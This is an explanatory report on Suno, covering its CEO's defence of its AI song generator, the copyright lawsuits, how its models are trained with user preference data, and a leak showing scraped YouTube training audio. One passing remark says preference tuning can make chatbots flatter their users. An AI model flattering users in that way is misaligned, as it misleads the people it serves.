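# Suno's chief executive and the defence of its AI music model, September 2026

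## What Mikey Shulman said, and why the industry distrusts Suno

Suno is a US company, based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, whose software turns a few words about style and subject into a complete song, with lyrics, a singing voice and instruments, in seconds. On 9 September 2026 it released v6, a new generation of its AI models and its first built under licences from the music industry. The best known licensor is Warner Music Group, one of the three "major labels". The other two, Universal Music Group and Sony Music, had not signed. They were suing Suno over its older models, which the company said it would retire the same day, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026).

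In the same week The New York Times ran a report by Ben Sisario that drew on an interview with Mikey Shulman, Suno's co-founder and chief executive. The Argentine news site Infobae republished it in Spanish on 12 September as *Tengo una visión del futuro* (2026), or "I have a vision of the future". In the Spanish version, Shulman said that people feel very good when they are creative, and that the company exists so that they can have that experience. Sisario also reported that the labels suing Suno regard it as a pirate operation that infringes copyright on a large scale, and that a growing number of artists fear a flood of generic, low-quality songs will bury their own.

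By then, Shulman had been making versions of this case for twenty months, and some of his earlier wording still affects how musicians interpret what he says.

### The company

According to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, Shulman and his three co-founders, Georg Kucsko, Martin Camacho and Keenan Freyberg, worked together at Kensho, a firm that applied AI to financial data. They started Suno in 2022, planning to analyse audio rather than generate music. In Sequoia Capital's May 2026 podcast *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, Shulman recalled a rough calculation that generating good music would require computing power and model size a couple of orders of magnitude beyond what was feasible. The plan changed when the team found a much more efficient way to compress sound. In April 2023 it released Bark, an open-source speech and audio model, and in the middle of that year it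 opened a music generator to users of the chat service Discord. Shortly before that, its clips had lasted 12.5 seconds and did not always contain the words users had asked for. A website followed at the end of 2023, and within five days 90 percent of the traffic had moved there.

Suno has grown fast since then. Unchained Music's *Suno Hits $300 Million in Revenue and 2 Million Subscribers* (2026) reports that paying subscribers doubled from one million to two million between November 2025 and February 2026, while annual recurring revenue (the current rate of subscription income, projected over a year) rose from $200 million to $300 million. Its February figures come from a LinkedIn post by Shulman. Revenue per subscriber fell from about $200 a year to about $150, presumably because newer customers are on cheaper plans. This does not seem to have deterred investors. The Statesman (2026) put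 Suno's value at $500 million in 2024, and by late 2025 it was $2.45 billion. In June 2026, Shulman's *The Next Chapter for Suno* (2026) announced a funding round of more than $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion.

The figure Suno quotes most, more than 100 million users, is a lifetime total that includes everyone who tried the service once and left. Infobae describes these users as people who have created songs with Suno, while Scientific American's *AI music is booming, and the player piano saw it coming* describes them as people who have accessed at least the free version. The total has barely grown since November 2025, when Shulman wrote of "nearly 100 million music makers" in Suno's *A new chapter in music creation*. Output is a better measure of activity. Lazarus (2026), in *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno is the future of music*, reported that users generate about seven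 million tracks a day.

### Who holds the rights in a song

Most of the dispute depends on the distinction between a song's two copyrights. One covers the recording, which is a particular performance of the song, and usually belongs to a record label. The other covers the composition, the words and music that anyone could perform, and belongs to the songwriters or their publisher. For example, Bonnie Raitt made "I Can't Make You Love Me" famous, but Mike Reid and Allen Shamblin wrote it, so the rights to her recording and the rights to their song have different owners.

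A collecting society, such as GEMA in Germany, licenses compositions on behalf of many songwriters and passes the royalties on to them. A distributor delivers independent artists' recordings to streaming services, usually without owning the recordings.

Anyone who copies a recording copies the composition inside it too. A licence from a label for its recordings does not by itself settle matters with the writers, which is why Suno could make peace with Warner and go on collecting lawsuits from publishers and societies. A performer's name and voice fall outside both copyrights, and other laws protect them. By the time of the v6 launch Suno had been in conflict with every type of rights holder in this chain, and had signed contracts with some of them. Music Business Worldwide listed most of the following steps in its report on the launch:

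- June 2024: Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in Boston over the recordings it had used for training. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), their trade body, coordinates the case. The labels also sued Suno's rival Udio.
- November 2025: Warner settled and became a partner. In the same month Koda, the Danish collecting society, sued in Copenhagen.
- April 2026: Believe, a distributor for independent artists, blocked songs made with Suno, as reported in Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*.
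- 31 July 2026: GEMA won its case against Suno at the Munich Regional Court.
- 17 August 2026: Round Hill Music, a publisher, sued Suno and the data-scraping firm Bright Data for damages that it says could exceed $1 billion.
- 25 August 2026: Universal and Sony added a claim that Suno had bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading.
- 1 September 2026: Suno admitted in its answer that it had taken training audio from YouTube. The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other artists filed a proposed class action over the use of their names and likenesses.
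- 2 September 2026: SOCAN, the Canadian collecting society, filed a claim in Canada's Federal Court.
- 8 September 2026: Believe reversed its position and announced a licence. BMG, a music company that both releases recordings and publishes songs, had already signed one.

### Shulman's defence

Shulman has never set out his case as a list, but five claims recur in his posts and interviews:

1. Making music is a great pleasure that most people never had, and Suno gives it to them.
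2. Suno broke no law when it trained its models on recordings without a licence.
3. Models built under licence are a blueprint for partnership with the industry, and will bring artists new income.
4. People who complain about AI "slop" confuse AI music with fraud, and repeat the fears that arose when teenagers began making music on laptops.
5. AI is a tool, and most music will have some of it inside.

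Shulman returns most often to the claim about pleasure, and he can point to some user behaviour to support it. He told Sequoia Capital that 90 percent of Suno's users create something on any given day, and that most don't do it to release the result. He compared this to cooking, which people enjoy even though a restaurant would serve them a better meal. In his June post, he mentions hospice patients who leave songs for their families, and carers who make personalised songs for people with dementia.

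The same claim led to his most damaging remark. In January 2025, on the venture capital podcast *The Twenty Minute VC*, he argued that making music took so much time and practice that it was "not really enjoyable", and that most people "don't enjoy the majority of the time they spend making music". Complete Music Update's *Suno CEO Mikey Shulman says making music sucks, skill doesn’t matter* (2025) covered the interview at length and with little sympathy. People mocked him on social media, and within days Shulman wrote that he had expressed the idea badly and had not meant to discourage anyone from learning music, as Mixmag's *CEO of AI music app Suno criticised* (2025) reported.

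A year later he was still apologising. He told Billboard that he wished he had chosen different words, and said much the same to the Associated Press, whose article WBUR published as *Mass.-based AI song generator startup Suno angered the music industry* (2026). But he regretted only the wording. He told the AP that perfect music takes many repetitions and that not all of those minutes are enjoyable, which is a milder version of his original claim. It would be difficult for him to abandon that claim, because if the hours of practice are a large part of the pleasure, software that removes the practice removes some of what Suno promises. He has been less consistent about skill. In the 2025 podcast he said that taste was becoming "the only thing that matters in art", but he later told the Guardian that people would still need 10,000 hours to make the best music in the world, though perhaps practising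 different things (Simpson, *We’re the Ozempic of the music industry*).

Shulman's legal position has hardly changed, but his reasons for it have varied. Suno's formal defence is fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying of protected works without permission, as Business Report's *From pirate to partner?* notes. In the 2025 podcast he appealed to common practice instead, calling training on copyrighted music "stock standard" and saying every AI company does it. In a blog post answering the RIAA, he compared training to a child learning to write rock songs by listening to them. A common practice may still be unlawful, and the comparison with a child assumes that a model learns from recordings in the relevant sense, which is a large part of what the labels dispute. In 2026 he told Billboard "what we did is legal", according to Music In Africa's *Suno CEO revises comments on music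 creation, outlines AI platform plans*. He has been vaguer about what Suno trained on. Suno had described its training material as music from "the open internet", and when the Guardian asked what that covered, he cited the litigation and trade secrets. The admission about YouTube came later, in court.

On launch day Shulman (2026), in *Introducing v6*, called the new models "a blueprint for how AI and the music industry can strengthen one another". He prefers to call the Warner deal a "partnership" rather than a "settlement". In 2025 he had already accused the music business of a "fixed pie mentality" and said he wanted a bigger industry with many more participants. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, supports him. Kyncl told Sisario that a company can get a say by coming in early, or it can watch and file lawsuits. Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and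 songwriters* (2026) reports that he expects income from what fans create to grow. However, the products that are supposed to pay individual artists did not exist yet. Shulman lists them in his post under "What comes next" and describes them as experiences built around particular artists who agree to take part and are paid when they do. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, told Axios that the licensing agreements include revenue sharing but would not give the terms.

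When Sequoia Capital asked Shulman about "slop", the common insult for mass-produced AI content, he said people use the word without a clear meaning. Some apply it to streaming fraud; he agreed that fraud is bad, but called the use of AI in it "an implementation detail". Others mean songs that nobody wants to hear. He said he had made two songs with his five-year-old the day before, which meant a lot to him but would interest almost no one else. He also compared AI to the laptops that let 13-year-olds make beats in their bedrooms. People feared a flood of music then too, he said, and the result was more bad music, more great music and new kinds of stars. Scientific American traced the precedents back to the player piano. The comparison is fair for the quantity of music, but it does not address the complaint about training, since a teenager with a laptop did not need a copy of everyone else's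 recordings to get started.

Shulman bases his claim that AI is an ordinary tool on what professionals do in private. He expects "the vast majority of music" to contain some AI, much as most of it now contains digital production or pitch correction, and he told Sequoia Capital that he knows of "tons" of charting tracks with small pieces of Suno in them. He did not name or count them. Repeating a comparison he credits to someone else, he calls Suno the Ozempic of the music industry, after the drug that many people take to lose weight, because "everybody is on it and nobody wants to talk about it". This is hard to check because it concerns use that people keep quiet about. Some users are open about it, including the singer-songwriter Ali Gatie, who told Axios that he turns rough ideas into demos with Suno and then finishes the songs with his producers. Shulman's favourite example is Xania Monet,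 the stage name of a poet who used the software to set a decade of her poems to music and found an audience for them.

### The case against Suno

The labels call what Suno did piracy, and the RIAA seeks up to $150,000 for each work. In the weeks before the June funding round closed, Universal and Sony asked the court to let them add more than 61,000 songs to the case. They said the evidence Suno had to hand over showed that it had trained on "millions" of their tracks. Suno asked the court to refuse. At the maximum rate, damages for those songs alone would exceed $9 billion, well above the company's value, though a court can award far less.

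Critics also think Suno acted deliberately. One of its investors told Rolling Stone that they would probably not have invested if the company had already done deals with labels, a remark that Complete Music Update set beside Shulman's talk of cooperation. On the critics' reading, Suno planned to go without licences, and the partnerships of 2025 and 2026 came only after its unlicensed models had made it too big to ignore. Shulman told the AP that working with the industry had always been the only way forward, but the order of events makes that hard to accept at face value.

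Tift Merritt, a singer-songwriter and co-chair of the Artists Rights Alliance, told the AP that AI companies had consumed musicians' work "in order to replace us", without consent or payment. She also worries that deals between labels and AI companies will leave out independent artists. Christopher "Topher" Townsend, a Mississippi rapper, uses Suno to make charting gospel songs under the name of a fictional singer, Solomon Ray. He told the AP that he understood why artists would be afraid, since Solomon Ray never gets sick or injured and works faster than he can. Mixmag cited a forecast by APRA AMCOS, an Australasian collecting society that represents songwriters, that AI could put 23 percent of artists' revenues at risk by 2028.

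Suno is also accused of imitating artists. The RIAA alleged in its suit that some of Suno's output bore a "strong resemblance to copyrighted recordings", and Isbell and his fellow plaintiffs accuse the company of exploiting their identities. Suno says their claims have no merit. Shulman usually answers that the software refuses requests that name an artist ("You can't make Ariana Grande songs"), and Brody told Axios in September that this block was still in place. Blocking names does not necessarily prevent a song from sounding like a singer the user didn't name.

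Critics also object that Suno will flood streaming services with songs. Shulman's main reply is that most songs never leave Suno. He may be right, but users make seven million a day, and if one in a hundred went out to streaming services, that would be 70,000 new tracks every day. He has also conceded more on this point than his opponents usually notice. When the host of the 2025 podcast suggested that AI would cheapen music by increasing the supply, Shulman allowed that it might lower the average value of any given piece while raising the value of music to society. Musicians live on the value of particular pieces, so he was conceding a good part of the economic complaint, and the benefit he described would go mostly to other people.

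Some of the distrust comes from Suno's behaviour since it began courting musicians. In June 2026 it announced Spark, an incubator for independent artists. The terms required participants to promote Suno and never criticise it, according to Stereogum's *$5.4B AI Music Company Suno Announces Indie Incubator* (2026). Earlier in the year Suno had hired Jeremy Sirota, the former head of Merlin, which negotiates licences for some 30,000 independent labels. Sirota had once warned technology companies not to treat independent music as raw material, and Complete Music Update reported his hiring with open scorn.

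Many of these critics don't object to AI itself. In an open letter in February 2026, Merritt and six other signatories praised "responsible AI as a tool for creation" and singled out Suno as a "smash and grab" business. The music lawyer John Strohm, who calls himself a tech optimist, has wondered whether Suno's aggressive entry has damaged the prospects of AI music in general. A properly licensed model could in principle win over people who hold this view. But Universal and Sony are suing over the recordings used to train Suno's earlier models, which v6 does not address.

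## How the model turns a prompt into a song

Suno has never published a technical report on how its models make songs, as Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026) note in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*. Outsiders rely on interviews with Shulman and on detailed descriptions of similar systems by the research groups that built them. Four months before the v6 launch, the host of Sequoia Capital's podcast asked Shulman what happens when someone requests an upbeat 90s hip-hop track about a road trip. His answer describes Suno's earlier models.

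### From prompt to cues

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, first write lyrics about a road trip. Shulman said that they will probably get it wrong because the prompt gives so little information, but that this is fine because the user can revise the result. Suno has its own lyric model, ReMi, according to Tianshi's (2026) company profile *Suno*, written for Contrary Research. Suno's software also expands "90s hip-hop" into a fuller set of cues about genre and style. A music model then turns the lyrics and cues into sound, generating the rapping, drums and bass together.

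Shulman didn't say what the cues look like, but the *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026) describes a very similar process in a song generator made by the Qwen Team, part of the Chinese company Alibaba. That system rewrites a request into lyrics and a list of tags covering genre, the character of the singer and the instrumental arrangement. For the road trip, the tags might include "boom bap, relaxed male rap, soul sample, vinyl crackle".

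According to Shulman, the music model has no built-in concept of a voice, an instrument or a note. Suno left these out on purpose, so the model starts from sound alone, which is much harder. Western music divides the octave into 12 tones, and he argued that a model with those tones built in could never produce any others. A fixed list of 200 instruments would limit it in the same way. He said users had made microtonal music, which uses pitches between the 12, and had put sitars into trap, a style of hip-hop.

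### Why sound needs compressing

Digital audio is a long list of numbers, each recording the height of a sound wave at one instant. Suno works with 48,000 numbers per second, so a three-minute song takes 180 × 48,000 = 8.64 million numbers, and twice that in stereo. If the chorus returns after a minute, the model has to match what came 2.88 million numbers earlier. Early neural networks generated sound one number at a time, but only as proofs of concept. Jukebox, a 2020 system that worked on a compressed form of audio, could produce whole songs with singing, but they had low fidelity and took hours to compute.

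The usual solution is a neural codec, a pair of networks trained together on real recordings. The encoder turns a short slice of sound into a few whole numbers, or audio tokens, and the decoder turns the tokens back into sound. Each token is the position of an entry in a fixed table, the codebook, much as a paint code stands for a colour on a chart. One entry describes a slice of music only roughly, so many codecs add corrections. The encoder picks the closest entry in the first codebook, subtracts it, picks the closest match to what remains from a second codebook, and so on:

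$$r_0=e,\qquad z_q=\arg\min_k \lVert r_{q-1}-C_{q,k}\rVert,\qquad r_q=r_{q-1}-C_{q,z_q}$$

Here *e* is the encoder's description of the slice, C is the set of codebooks, z is the token chosen at each stage, and r is the remainder. If the last few corrections are missing, the music gets coarser but stays recognisable.

Modrzejewski and colleagues work through the arithmetic for MusicGen, an open model that Meta released in 2023. Its codec divides sound into 50 slices a second and describes each with four tokens, chosen from codebooks of 2,048 entries. That makes 200 tokens a second, or 36,000 for a three-minute song. These figures are for mono sound at a lower sampling rate, and Suno's are not public. Some newer codecs compress sound much further, such as the one in Qwen-Music, which produces 25 tokens a second from a codebook of 32,768 entries, or 4,500 for the same song. Its developers trained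 the codec to preserve lyrics, melody and harmony, and a separate model has to fill in most of the acoustic detail afterwards.

Suno's model almost certainly doesn't predict all 48,000 numbers a second, though Shulman's remark that music is "just a sound wave" might suggest it does. Efficient compression, which is what a codec provides, led Suno into making music.

### One token after another

Shulman said that Suno chose autoregression, the method behind most chatbots. An autoregressive model generates a sequence one element at a time, and each choice depends on everything before it. If x₁ to x_T are the audio tokens of a song, the model assigns the whole song a probability by multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps:

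$$p(x_1,\ldots,x_T\mid \text{lyrics, style})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1},\text{lyrics, style})$$

Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next in real recordings. To make a song, the model draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Once a few bars of the road-trip song have set a tempo, a drum hit on the next beat becomes likely, and so does the next syllable of the lyrics. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce two different songs.

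This method works less well for long songs. *YuE* (2025), the paper on an open song generator from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the research collective M-A-P, reports that the model followed lyrics supplied at the start less closely after about 3,000 audio tokens and stopped following them altogether beyond 6,000. The developers solved this by dividing each song into sections, about 14 on average, and placing each section's lyrics directly before its audio.

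The main alternative is diffusion, which works on a whole stretch of music at once. In training, the computer mixes random noise ε into a compressed recording h₀, giving h_t = α_t h₀ + σ_t ε, where α_t and σ_t set the proportions, and the network learns to estimate the noise. To generate music, it starts from pure noise and removes a little in each pass over the whole stretch. A longer song needs more computation per pass but not more passes, whereas an autoregressive model needs more steps for every extra second.

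When Suno chose between these methods, most tools could make only 10 or 12 seconds of music, according to Shulman. He wanted whole songs, because a song tells a story, and he accepted poor sound to get them. He said that all of Suno's competitors had "way crisper audio" and that anyone could recognise a Suno song within a second because it sounded so bad.

That may well have been the right decision in 2023, but the trade-off has since weakened. In 2025 an open system called DiffRhythm generated full songs in seconds with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Modrzejewski and colleagues mention only one comparison of the two approaches that used the same data and architecture, and neither approach was better overall. Many recent systems combine the two, using an autoregressive model to work out the song in tokens and a diffusion-type model to turn the tokens into detailed sound. Suno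 may have since done the same, but it hasn't said whether it has.

### Learning from what users choose

A model trained only to predict recordings learns what music is like, but not what people enjoy. Suno learns what people enjoy by making two versions of a song for each request and recording "signals" about which one the user preferred. The company told Music Business Worldwide that these signals are the "user data" that went into v6, and that this data does not include audio that users uploaded.

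The standard way to learn from such choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each version a score r for how much people like it, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

If the scores are equal, a listener picks A half the time. A one-point lead raises that to 73 percent, and a two-point lead to 88 percent. Nobody can observe the scores directly, so engineers train another network, the reward model, to assign scores that fit the choices people made.

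The music model then generates songs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring songs more likely. A penalty keeps the music model close to its earlier version, since it might otherwise drift towards strange sounds that happen to score well. This is reinforcement learning, which Shulman said Suno uses to feed preferences back into its models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, needs no reward model. It replaces the score r in the formula with β log(p/p_ref), where p is the probability the model now gives a song, p_ref is the probability it gave before tuning, and β controls how far it may drift. Suno hasn't said which formulas it uses.

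Published results suggest that this stage matters a great deal. *LeVo 2* (Lei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured its effect on an open song generator built by researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent. Music professionals rated the songs from 1 to 10 after each stage of training. The average score for overall musicality was 4.61 after basic training, 5.02 after further training on a small set of excellent songs, and 5.37 after two rounds of DPO. Musicality can also conflict with accurate lyrics. Tuning an intermediate version for musicality alone made it sing more of the lyrics wrongly, and tuning it for correct lyrics alone reduced musicality.

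LeVo 2 learned mostly from an automated judge, and such judges are imperfect. The best one in *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), a study of reward models for music, agreed with listeners on 78 percent of the pairs in one collection and 73 percent in another, where guessing would get 50. Suno has real listeners, and far more of them than any university could recruit. *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak and colleagues, 2025) gathered 15,000 comparisons from 2,500 people. Suno's users make seven million tracks a day, which could produce up to 3.5 million pairs. Even if only one pair in 200 gave a usable signal, Suno would collect more comparisons in a day than that whole study did.

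So Shulman's claim that preference data gives Suno much of its edge is plausible. He acknowledged that a model can win by 10 or 15 percent in Suno's tests without a matching rise in how much people use it. The host suggested that text companies have to be careful with this kind of data because it can make chatbots flatter their users, but that music has less of a problem, and Shulman agreed completely. But preference tuning can also make a music model's output less varied, as Modrzejewski and colleagues point out, because it rewards whatever most people pick. Suno has published nothing on whether this has happened to its models.

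### How open systems compare

Open song generators began producing full-length songs with vocals in 2025, within a year of the commercial products. Early ones were clearly worse than Suno, but the gap has narrowed quickly. In May 2026, Lei and colleagues asked 20 music professionals to rate 200 songs from each of nine systems, half in Chinese and half in English. The table shows seven of the systems. The last column gives the share of speech sounds in the lyrics that each system sang wrongly.

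| System | Model weights | Overall musicality (1–10) | Vocal sound quality (1–10) | Lyric errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v5 | Closed | 5.72 | 6.77 | 12.4% |
| Mureka v8 | Closed | 5.69 | 6.72 | 10.0% |
| LeVo 2 | Open | 5.48 | 6.53 | 8.6% |
| MiniMax Music 2.5+ | Closed | 5.22 | 6.49 | 7.8% |
| ACE-Step 1.5 | Open | 4.76 | 5.62 | 19.4% |
| HeartMuLa | Open | 4.07 | 4.98 | 19.9% |
| YuE | Open | 3.05 | 3.89 | 20.1% |

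LeVo 2's developers ran this test themselves, and such results can change a lot with the prompts and the measuring software. *YuE2* (2026), the paper on YuE's successor, puts ACE-Step 1.5's lyric errors at 7.5 percent and LeVo 2's at 26.1 percent, which reverses their ranking. Results for Qwen-Music also differ between tests. In the Qwen Team's blind test, professional raters narrowly preferred it to Suno v5.5, with 50.3 percent of the votes. But the *Qwen-Music Technical Report* also reproduces an independent leaderboard that puts Suno v5.5 first and Qwen-Music third, 54 points behind. The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which are Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale, and a 54-point lead normally means winning about 58 percent of the time.

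YuE2 came out on 9 September 2026, the same day as Suno v6, and its makers later compared the two. For each of 192 prompts, software picked the best of eight YuE2 songs, while the Suno song was the better of two, which gave YuE2 some advantage. Expert listeners preferred YuE2 to Suno v4.5 by 57.3 percent to 30.5, with the rest ties. They were almost evenly split between YuE2 and v5, at 40.4 percent to 39.9, and preferred v6 to YuE2 by 59.3 percent to 31.6.

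This is useful evidence about v6 because it comes from a competitor with no reason to flatter Suno. It suggests that v6 is better than v5, although v6's training data leaves out Universal's and Sony's recordings. But the comparison is indirect, because the listeners judged v5 and v6 against YuE2, not against each other.

Automatic scoring ranked the systems in nearly the opposite order to the experts. On SongBench, which uses software to rate musical quality, v6 averaged 6.56, below v5 at 6.87 and YuE2 at 6.96. Music has several benchmarks, although Shulman told Sequoia Capital that it has none. Still, the disagreement between SongBench and the experts supports his broader point that taste is hard to measure.

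Some open research now depends on Suno. *Muse* (2026) describes a song generator whose makers built its training set by prompting Suno v5. They call the songs fully licensed and say they avoided copyrighted source audio. That is true only of the material they handled directly, because v5 comes from the generation of models at issue in the labels' lawsuit.

### Is music a scale problem?

"Music is really not a scale problem," Shulman said in the same interview. He thinks people are wrong to expect music models to improve as language models do when companies make them much larger. He described Suno's models as "pretty small", which also lets them return songs faster. He attributed progress mainly to research and preference data.

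Good song models are small. YuE2 has 3.58 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), while the largest language models have hundreds of billions or more. YuE2 beat all eight open systems in its SongBench comparison, including six larger ones. In *Generating Piano Music with Transformers* (2025), quality generally rose with size, but a model with 950 million parameters did worse than one with 439 million. That study used written notes and a small dataset, so it is weak evidence about full songs.

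Lei and colleagues ran a more direct test by retraining LeVo 2 with one thing changed at a time. A version half the size scored 5.30 for musicality instead of 5.48, a small drop but larger than the margin of error. Removing the quality labels they had attached to the training songs lowered the score much more, to 4.92. So far, these results fit what Shulman said.

Their result for data fits less well. When the researchers cut the training set from 500,000 hours of songs to 200,000, musicality fell to 5.27 and lyric errors rose from 8.6 percent to 14.3 percent. The model also became noticeably worse at including the instruments named in a prompt. Other developers evidently also expect more music to help. YuE2's makers used about 346,000 hours, which would take nearly 40 years to play, and the Qwen Team used more than five million.

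Shulman is therefore mostly right about the size of the models, but "not a scale problem" plays down how much music they need. This is convenient for Suno because the labels are suing over the recordings it trained on, and those recordings would matter less if its quality came almost entirely from research and user feedback.

### Does musical knowledge get in the way?

Published work also complicates Shulman's claim that musical knowledge constrains a model. YuE reports that when a single token represented both the singing and the backing, the backing could drown out the words, especially in metal. The model learned better with separate tokens for each. LeVo 2 first plans the two together and then refines them separately. Removing the second step lowered its rating for vocal sound quality from 6.53 to 4.92.

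YuE2 writes a score, with melody, chords, key and tempo, before it makes any sound. It can also skip the score, which let its makers test whether the score helped. *YuE2* reports that experts preferred the songs with a score by 49.3 percent to 34.6 percent. In one pair made from the same prompt, the song with a score repeated its opening idea an octave higher in the chorus, while the other mostly repeated a single four-note pattern.

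This suggests that some musical structure makes ordinary songs better, and those are presumably most of what Suno's users want. That is consistent with what Shulman told Sequoia Capital, that Suno is very good at country and pop, which he thinks may be more formulaic than other genres. It doesn't refute his argument, though, because he was talking about range more than average quality. The experts said which song they preferred, but nobody tested whether writing a score first makes microtonal music or a new genre less likely.

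### What v6 changes

Even after launching v6, Suno has not disclosed the size of its models, the design of its codec, how many hours of music it trained on, what it counts as a signal of preference, or whether v6 is still autoregressive. Brody told Music Business Worldwide that Suno trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on different data from its predecessors, and told Axios that it incorporates technical and preference lessons from those earlier models. Both can be true, because a new model can start with none of the old one's parameters and still benefit from years of users choosing between the old one's songs.

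The new generation consists of three models, which Shulman introduced in his launch post:

- **v6** is the main model, for subscribers on the two paid plans. Suno describes it as reliable and precise, and recommends it to people who know what they want.
- **v6-wild** is for the same subscribers. Its results are meant to be more varied and less predictable, and users can take an idea from it back to v6 for refinement.
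- **v6-mini** is a faster and more efficient version that everyone can use, including people who don't pay.

Many of the new features are for editing. A user who likes the road-trip song but not its chorus can ask for a gospel choir there and keep the rest, or change a single word of the lyrics. Users can also combine the vocals of one of their songs with the drums of another, or isolate a guitar riff and build a new beat around it. A request can include audio, images and video as well as text. Some of these features require software that can tell a guitar from a voice, which Shulman had said the music model does not do. Suno may use separate tools for this, since its editing program, Suno Studio, could already split songs into vocal and instrumental tracks.

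Suno says v6 understands more of the language musicians use, and Brody told Axios that it follows detailed instructions better. The *YuE2* tests offer slight support for this, with v6 scoring 4.63 out of 5 for following prompts and v5.5 scoring 4.59. However, v6 had a higher lyric error rate, at 7.6 percent against 6.0 percent.

Suno hasn't explained what makes v6-wild wilder. Two simple methods would be to let the model choose unlikely tokens more often or to tune it less strongly towards what most users prefer. In the same tests, v6-wild scored slightly below v6 for musical quality and about the same for following prompts. The tests didn't measure how much its songs differ from one another, though that variety is the main reason to use it. They also left out v6-mini, so there is no comparable evidence for Shulman's claim that v6-mini gives better and faster results than any other free music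 model.

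## Where the training recordings came from

Suno has admitted in court that it took music from YouTube to train the models it offered until September 2026. Suno says it trained v6 on different, licensed recordings. The evidence about the older models is fairly strong because it includes Suno's own court filings, leaked source code and a German judgment. Nearly everything known about v6 comes from Suno, and Universal and Sony dispute it.

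### The models before v6

Suno disclosed little about its training data until it was sued. In 2023 one of its founders described it as a "mix of proprietary and public data". When the labels accused the company directly, before suing, it replied that its training data was "confidential business information", according to UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment's *First Amended Complaint* (2026). Responding in court in August 2024, Suno said it had trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, and that these tens of millions of recordings presumably included some of the labels' own.

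In May 2025 Suno told the labels that it had downloaded audio from YouTube with open-source tools such as YT-DL and YT-DLP. The labels tried to add this to their case in September 2025, and Suno resisted until Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV allowed it in August 2026. The labels already knew about the downloading, but Suno's answer of 1 September 2026 put it on the public record as the company's own statement. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI* (2026) reports that Suno admitted using YT-DLP to obtain training audio from YouTube and repeated at five further points that it had taken audio from the site.

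Suno made the same admission on 20 October, in its answer to a second lawsuit by Universal and Sony. It added that it had built its models by showing the program millions of sound recordings to derive statistical insights, according to *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026), a summary by PayAuthors, a website that tracks AI copyright cases. Suno said it did not know whether the labels owned the recordings listed in that suit.

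When someone plays a song on YouTube, the site sends the audio in small pieces, which the player discards after use. Stream ripping saves that audio as a permanent file. YouTube makes this harder with what the labels call a "rolling cipher", which hides the web address of the underlying file, as Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* explains. A ripping program works out the address and downloads the file. Suno has admitted using such a program but has not admitted bypassing any protection, and it says it doesn't know what YouTube intended its technology to do. Suno's terms of service, in force since 3 September, forbid users from stream-ripping songs from Suno.

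YouTube was not the only source. In 2026 a hacker broke into Suno and gave source code, apparently from 2023 and 2024, to the technology news site 404 Media. Comments in one file list datasets and their length, which 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* published:

| Name in the code | Apparent source | Hours of audio |
|---|---|---|
| ytm_tagged | YouTube Music | 152,162 |
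| youtube_music | YouTube Music | 113,879 |
| pond5_music | Pond5, a stock music library | 62,117 |
| imslp | International Music Score Library Project | 19,514 |
| genius_hq | Genius, a lyrics site | 17,615 |
| deezer | Deezer, a streaming service | 12,287 |
| jamendo | Jamendo, a music library | 3,726 |
| free sound | Freesound, a sound library | 410 |
| musescore_lyrics | MuseScore, a sheet music site | 103 |

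The total is about 382,000 hours, or nearly 44 years of continuous sound. If "ytm" stands for YouTube Music and the datasets don't overlap, about 70 percent came from there. Another file listed 2,013,545 clips in the YouTube Music collection. Dividing the collection's hours by that number gives an average of about three minutes and 24 seconds, so the clips were probably whole songs. At that length, the full list would contain under seven million tracks, well short of the "tens of millions" Suno admits to. The leak therefore probably shows only part of what Suno collected.

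The Munich court that ruled for GEMA in July also found that Suno had used songs in training and downloaded some by stream ripping. The judgment is not yet final, according to the *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Case Tracker* from the law firm CMS.

It is less clear whether Suno gathered all of this itself. Round Hill Music also names Bright Data, a firm that uses software to collect website material in bulk, in its suit and evidently holds it partly responsible. Round Hill has said it does not intend to settle. The labels' own suit also allows for up to ten unnamed defendants who may have helped Suno scrape or copy recordings. Suno named a program in its September admission but did not identify a supplier.

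### What Suno says went into v6

Brody gave the fullest account of v6's training data on launch day, in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026). He said Suno trained v6 from scratch on music licensed from partners and on user data, and that the most important input was the team's accumulated research and its knowledge of what users want. He said the new data "doesn't include data from Universal or Sony". Warner decided which of its music to give Suno.

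He declined to be specific when Engadget asked how the models work (*Suno trained its v6 AI music models with help from Warner*). The announcement also omits the catalogues, the amount of music and the training method. Constantin (2026), in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, called this a significant gap because the whole launch depended on the difference between licensed and disputed models.

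Brody also didn't distinguish recordings from compositions. Warner's artists often record songs published by Universal's or Sony's companies, so a model trained only on Warner's recordings would almost certainly still learn from some of those songs. Universal's and Sony's lawsuits against Suno concern recordings, so they don't cover the use of compositions.

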